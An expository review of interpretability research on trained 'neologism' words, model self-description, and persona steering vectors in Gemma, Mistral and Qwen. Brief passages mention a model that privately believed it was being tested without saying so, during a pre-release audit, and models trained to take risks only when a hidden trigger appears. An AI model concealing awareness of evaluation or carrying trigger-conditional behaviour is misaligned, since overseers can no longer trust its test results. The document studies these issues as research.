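To test this explanation, the researchers could train the same concept from several starting words and see whether the synonyms change, or put unrelated words into "Give me a ... answer" and measure how many shorten the reply. The published tables include neither control, but they do contain some evidence that not every odd request has an effect. "Record", one of the synonyms for the single-sentence word, left the average at 42.8 sentences, and "citation" closed only 14% of the gap. The 65% for "lack" is probably more than a reaction to strange phrasing,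 but without a baseline we can't tell how unusual it is. "Lack" also isn't among the synonyms Gemma gave for the single-sentence word in the main experiments, such as "statement", "declaration" and "record".

Repeating the question does not remove such errors. Gemma gave "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro" as synonyms for ~wrong, in the same order, in all three versions of that question. Kutsyk and Zieliński found similarly consistent false reports from an earlier method, Introspection Adapters. This method trains one reporting adapter on many models with known behaviours, then applies it to new models. For some hidden behaviours, the adapter gave almost no true reports, and over 95% of its reports described behaviours the model did not have.

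Researchers had already found that a trained vector's effect can differ from its apparent meaning. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) examined soft prompts by finding the existing words closest to the trained vectors. For a given task, the researchers could train a prompt to have an arbitrary nearest text, even the definition of a contradictory task, and still come within 2% of the best prompt's performance. This was easier with larger models. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had more success by having the model generate a description from its internal representations of the prompt. The descriptions became more faithful as the prompts got better at their tasks. The word for using "like" is a reason not to rely on that pattern, since it steers almost perfectly but Gemma describes it badly.

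### Mistral's answers and invented words

Park and colleagues put the same twelve questions to Mistral 7B. Its descriptions of their two words were mostly sound. It described ~kidmode answers as simple, clear and easy for children to understand, and gave "childlike", "innocent" and "uncomplicated" as synonyms. For ~short it gave "brief" and "concise", but also "momentary" and "fleeting", which describe time, not text. Twice it added that these words were similar in meaning to "Average". Park and colleagues had started the embedding from "general", so the starting word seems to have left a trace in this model too.

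The models did poorly when asked for an instruction that would cause the behaviour. For both words, Mistral suggested taking a deep breath before responding. Gemma had similar trouble with ~wrong, and one of the instructions it proposed was to explain how to build a self-aware AI from household materials. The most direct request for introspection was thus among the least reliable. Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 condense Mistral's replies into instructions for a plug-in evaluation, but their table of results has no score for those instructions.

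When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe ~kidmode answers, it occasionally produced words that do not exist in English, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone". Park and colleagues consider whether the model built this word from meaningful parts, with "poor" in the sense of unadorned. Their main hypothesis is that the model was trying to write ~kidmode and produced a jumble of existing word pieces, because the training responses never contained the new token. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, they had not blocked that token during generation. They did not test this hypothesis, and a few outputs are not enough to show that a model coins words for its own concepts.

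### Describing what training has taught

Self-verbalization is a form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model learns something from many training examples that never state it outright, then uses it to answer a different kind of question. The nearest precedent is *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way and then asked them about that behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that had learned to make risky decisions and described its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking".

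Betley and colleagues mostly asked questions that allowed only short or structured answers. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reused their set-up in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* and list typical questions, which ask a model to say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety, or to rate the security of its code from 0 to 100. These questions name the property, so the model only has to pick a word or a number. To give a free description, the model also has to identify the property, which is harder and more useful to someone who does not know what the training data taught. A free description also exposes errors that a choice between two words would hide, such as Gemma's remarks about solitary thoughts.

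Free descriptions also had some precedent. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Treutlein and colleagues in which models learned a numerical function from examples of its inputs and outputs and could then describe it in words. The function had a random six-letter codename. Wang and colleagues showed that Gemma 3 12B could do this without fine-tuning if they trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations only at the codename. This is close to neologism learning, except that a neologism's vector enters at the input instead of in a later layer.

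They tentatively suggest that the model already represents the concept and uses that representation for many tasks. Training would then find a vector that activates the representation, so the model can act on the concept and answer questions about it. Bozoukov and colleagues' results fit this account. With one trained steering vector, 87% of a model's answers about its insecure code counted as self-aware, compared with 85% after fine-tuning. The same mechanism would explain how a neologism can steer Gemma and how Gemma can also describe what it means.

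It would not make every description trustworthy. When Wang and colleagues retrained the vector for one function from different random seeds, the resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions. If many vectors can produce the same behaviour, each may also carry other associations, and a starting word is one plausible source of them. Wang and colleagues also had little success in getting their model to report a conditional behaviour, taking risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, even though it had learned the behaviour almost perfectly.

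Hewitt writes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody has characterized when such abilities appear. He asks whether they are less likely for tasks that depend less on particular words. The results for the seven concepts don't clearly answer this. Frequent use of "like" depends most on a particular word, but Gemma's replies described it worst.

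## What new words can and cannot show about a model's own concepts

In their main experiments, the researchers already knew what each word was supposed to mean, so they could tell when Gemma described one badly. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues have the more ambitious aim of using new words to help people learn concepts that a model has and people lack. There would be no known meaning to compare with the model's description of such a word.

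### The argument for new words

Their first example of such a concept comes from Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised experts because it was so unlike how top humans usually play. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognized a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still do not understand. This is a guess, since AlphaGo also searched through many possible continuations before it moved, and a search can find a strong move that no general concept explains.

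The evidence from chess is firmer. Earlier studies had found counterparts of familiar human ideas, such as king safety, in chess programs. Schut and colleagues, including Kim, looked for concepts that were new to people in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title. Hewitt and colleagues stress the choice of pupils, because a new concept has to lie just beyond what the learner already understands, and world champions are the people most likely to be able to grasp AlphaZero's ideas.

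Schut and colleagues' study of AlphaZero shows that a machine can have useful concepts that experts lack but can learn. It does not show that people need trained words to learn such concepts, because the study used a different method. Language models may also differ less from people than AlphaZero does, because they learn largely from human writing.

Hewitt and colleagues also argue that words help people choose a level of detail. A full record of a network's computations describes its behaviour exactly, but nobody can understand a large network that way. Saying that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is easy to understand, but too vague to help anyone control the program or decide when to trust it. Words that survive in a language usually fall between these extremes, general enough for people to keep using them and specific enough to be informative. A trained embedding has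 not been through this selection. Its level of detail comes from the response pairs researchers choose, and only repeated use would show whether people find it helpful.

The third argument concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Because the name is familiar, people may assume that the unit responds to exactly what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version a new name to remind people that it probably differs from the human concept in ways researchers have not yet found. A new name cannot reveal those differences, but it can discourage people from assuming there are none. The later experiments lose some of this benefit because readers already have expectations about a label such as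 ~flattery.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that new words are unnecessary because English speakers can explain an unfamiliar concept by combining familiar ones, even if the explanation is long. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions make communication cumbersome and are hard to combine. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one could not easily form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

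This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's title, that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary. The later experiments also weaken that claim, because self-verbalization translates a new word into ordinary English, and instructions based on Gemma's answers steered the model nearly as well as the new words did. Those words stood for human concepts, though, so the results leave open whether English could do the same for a concept that only a model has.

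Another objection is that the problem will disappear as models grow. Language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poetry and code, so their concepts may keep getting closer to ours. Hewitt and colleagues answer that models still react to things people cannot make sense of. For example, changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter the response. They add that machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap, because people by definition do not know how to do what those machines can do.

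The first part of this reply shows that differences remain, but not that they will last. The second part is too quick to infer unfamiliar concepts from superior ability. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic but has no concept that they lack, and a model might likewise surpass experts by applying familiar ideas faster and more reliably. AlphaZero shows that superhuman play can involve unfamiliar concepts. Whether language models develop more of them as they improve has to be measured, and the position paper does not measure it.

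Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, might raise a different challenge. On their view, the goal should be an exact account with as little abstraction as possible, or a complete map of the network's features and what each one does. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such a map could keep up with the size of new models. They note that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand it well. They also ask which level of description would count as exact, since one could describe a network by its layers, its individual units, its code or even the atoms of the chips it runs on.

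Hewitt and colleagues are right that a complete description is not the same as understanding. The comparison with the worm is weaker, because its map is only a wiring diagram, whereas researchers can read and change every number in an artificial network. New words also do not replace a mechanistic account. Hewitt and colleagues place new words between mechanistic research and behavioural testing, which looks only at a model's output. In practice their experiments are closer to behavioural testing, because they measure how a word changes Gemma's answers and do not trace how the layers turn the word's embedding into a short or flattering reply.

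### Human concepts and machine concepts

The same training procedure can teach a model a human concept or extract a concept from the model. To extract a concept, researchers need pairs of responses that differ in a way the model determines and people do not yet understand. The new word then stands for that difference, which researchers can study by using the word in requests or asking the model about it.

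Nearly all the experiments in the ICLR paper give the model a human concept. Hewitt and colleagues specified the seven simple concepts and those from *AxBench* in English before they made the training data. The word ~likely is a partial exception, because whether an answer counts as likely depends on the probability a Gemini model assigns to it. But the researchers still chose the property and set the threshold, and the concept came from Gemini, while the model learning the word was Gemma. The experiment tested whether the word could control answers and combine with other words, not which answers Gemini assigns high probability.

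The position paper includes one small trial of getting a concept from a model. Hewitt and colleagues sampled several answers from Gemma to each LIMA instruction and had Gemma score them. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. They then trained a new word for Gemma's own concept of "good", using the request "Give me a response you think is" followed by that word.

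To test it, they asked for answers that were "extremely" good or "extremely not" good in this new sense, and had Gemma score 50 samples of each, which averaged 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The difference is modest, but Gemma gives most answers a 4, which leaves little room for a larger one. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the answer was effusive and used rich language. Asking for one that was extremely not good produced a refusal on the grounds that unsafe recipes could cause harm. The training included no negated requests.

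The refusal fits Gemma's scoring, since refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. But the researchers could see that pattern in the scores without training a word. They also report no comparison with the ordinary English "good", which might have produced a similar difference. The trial shows that a new word can express a preference taken from a model's own ratings, but not yet that people learned anything about those ratings from the word that they could not have learned by reading the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

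### A word for an "evil" steering vector

Researchers outside Google DeepMind have since tried the method on a model's own steering vectors, which are directions added to its internal activations to change its behaviour. They wanted to know how the model would interpret them. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

They made the vectors by the method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, which compares a model's activations when it displays a trait with its activations when it does not. For evil, they prompted Qwen to answer the same questions in an evil way and in a normal way. They averaged the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

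$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{a}_{\text{normal}}$$

Adding $v$ to the activations while Qwen wrote made its answers evil. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, gave the steered answers an average of 92.9 out of 100 for evil. The researchers also used the vector for measurement. They ran finished answers through the unmodified model, recorded the activations $a$, and calculated how far these pointed along the vector:

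$$\text{projection} = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Evil answers had much higher projections than normal ones. By both of the usual tests, then, the vector seemed to stand for evil.

The researchers next trained two new words. The chosen responses for the first were the evil answers that Qwen had written when prompted, and those for the second were answers it had written with the vector applied. When the researchers asked Qwen about the first word, it gave a plainly evil description. A judge model condensed Qwen's descriptions of the second into one instruction, which amounted to a masochistic existential dread with evil as only a minor part.

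Both words were trained the same way, so the method alone does not turn evil into dread. The difference must come from the training text, and so probably from how the vector changed Qwen's writing. The condensed description could still mislead, because the judge may have picked up the gloomy tone of Qwen's replies as well as what they said about the word. The researchers therefore tested the idea of dread without the new word, by prompting Qwen to write answers that were dreadful but not evil. When asked for advice on becoming powerful, for example, it called power "a grim mirage" in an uncaring cosmos.

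| Answers from Qwen | Average evil score | Projection on the "evil" vector |
|---|---|---|
| Steered with the vector | 92.9 | far above normal answers |
| Written with the word trained on steered answers | 80.2 | higher still, by over two standard deviations |
| Prompted to be dreadful but not evil | 18.7 | about as far above normal as steered answers |

An answer can therefore have a high projection on the "evil" vector while containing little evil. The researchers conclude that the vector is better described as a dread vector, and that dread brings out evil when the model expresses it freely. In the reverse test, a detailed prompt for answers that were evil but not dreadful gave slightly lower projections than the prompt for dread without evil. This supports their conclusion, but the small difference suggests that the vector also partly represents evil.

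The results for the other two traits were less dramatic. Qwen described the word for sycophancy mainly as warmth, and its synonyms included "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels". Answers that were warm but not sycophantic again had high projections. Their sycophancy score was 55.4, clearly below the 89.1 for steered answers but still substantial. Qwen's description of the word for hallucination was closer to mysticism. Mystical answers also had high projections, but their hallucination score did not fall much. They tended to correct a false claim and then play along with it. For example, one might note that Kennedy never met aliens and then imagine that he had. The judge counted this as hallucination, which is debatable.

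The pattern for the trained words held across several random seeds and steering strengths, though only on this one model. To check whether training on steered text was enough to explain the high projections, the researchers calculated a new steering vector from the steered answers. It behaved much like the original but made the writing less coherent. They cannot fully explain why a trained word aligns with the vector better than the vector's own output does.

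One reader of the experiment thought that the evil training text sounded more like a melodramatic performance of evil than the real thing. If so, the vector may have captured the text accurately, and the mistake was calling the text evil. Qwen's plainly evil description of the word trained on the prompted text counts somewhat against this. Another reader noted that a projection measures only one direction in a space with thousands of them. Two texts can have the same projection and differ in almost every other respect, so a high value does not prove that dread is the vector's main content. Testing answers in other dark or theatrical styles, with neither dread nor evil, would help settle this.

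A vector may also not have a single meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered well towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt trained the vectors to produce these effects, so the results show that such effects are possible, but not how common they are. Hewitt rejects the reply that vectors made by other methods are more natural, and argues that researchers should expect a network to process any intervention in complicated ways. The same caution applies to a neologism, because its embedding is also a vector found by training. A description of the neologism may hold for the requests that researchers tried but fail for others.

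### How the method compares with other tools

The experiment with Qwen used neologisms alongside an older technique with different strengths. Probes are small functions trained to read a known property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders do not need researchers to name the properties in advance.

| Method | What it takes in | What it yields | Does it alter the forward pass? |
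|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations labelled with a known property | A function that detects the property | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations | A set of features that people then have to interpret | Not for reading, but steering with a feature does |
| Steering vector | Usually activations from contrasting responses | A direction for steering or measuring | Yes, when used for steering |
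| Neologism | Prompts with chosen and rejected responses | A word for use in prompts, which the model can also describe | No, it only adds a new input |

A steering vector changes intermediate results in the forward pass, the computation from input to output, and this often makes the writing somewhat worse. In the Qwen experiment, answers written with the trained words were generally more coherent than steered ones. However, a neologism has to start from a contrast in text. It cannot be used to search a model for unknown concepts, as a sparse autoencoder can, and unlike a probe, it does not show whether a concept is active while the model answers an ordinary question.

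The position paper treats probes and related methods as tools for concepts that people and models already share. The "evil" vector suggests that this gives those methods too much credit. Its makers started from a familiar human concept, and the vector passed the usual tests, but it also responded to text that people would not call evil. The new word helped because the model's description of it gave the researchers a different hypothesis, which they could test with the vector.

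Translating activations into text is a more direct way to get descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together at Anthropic, one to turn an activation into a written explanation and the other to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. This method needs no pairs of responses and applies to activations from ordinary use. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

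### Why a description that works may not be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes, not just if it sounds plausible or is useful. Hewitt and colleagues say in the position paper that neologisms do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They propose judging a word by whether people can do something useful with it. Suppose a model's idea of a good answer matches ours except that it favours longer answers. A user could then ask for answers that are good in the model's sense but short, and check whether they are both.

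Plug-in evaluation applies a similar standard to descriptions. A success is causal evidence that a description affects the measured behaviour. But two inputs can produce the same result through different processes, as ~wrong and the instruction to write gibberish did. A model might write briefly because it is trying to be concise or because it is refusing to engage, and a word count cannot distinguish the two. Comparing the activations that the word and its description produce would test more directly whether the model processes them alike.

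Even a perfect description of the new word might not reveal a concept that the model normally uses. The trained embedding could produce a combination of internal activity that never arises when the model reads ordinary text. To show that the model already had the concept, researchers would need evidence from prompts without the new word. The projections in the Qwen experiment are a step toward this, because the researchers measured them in the unmodified model on answers that Qwen had written without the word.

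Checking against activations does not remove the difficulty either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful or easy to interpret. Two copies of a model could in principle reconstruct accurately using phrases that mean something different to them than to a human reader. They therefore checked their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompts. A comparable check for a neologism would be to use the description to predict how the model will behave on a task unlike the training data, and then test that prediction.
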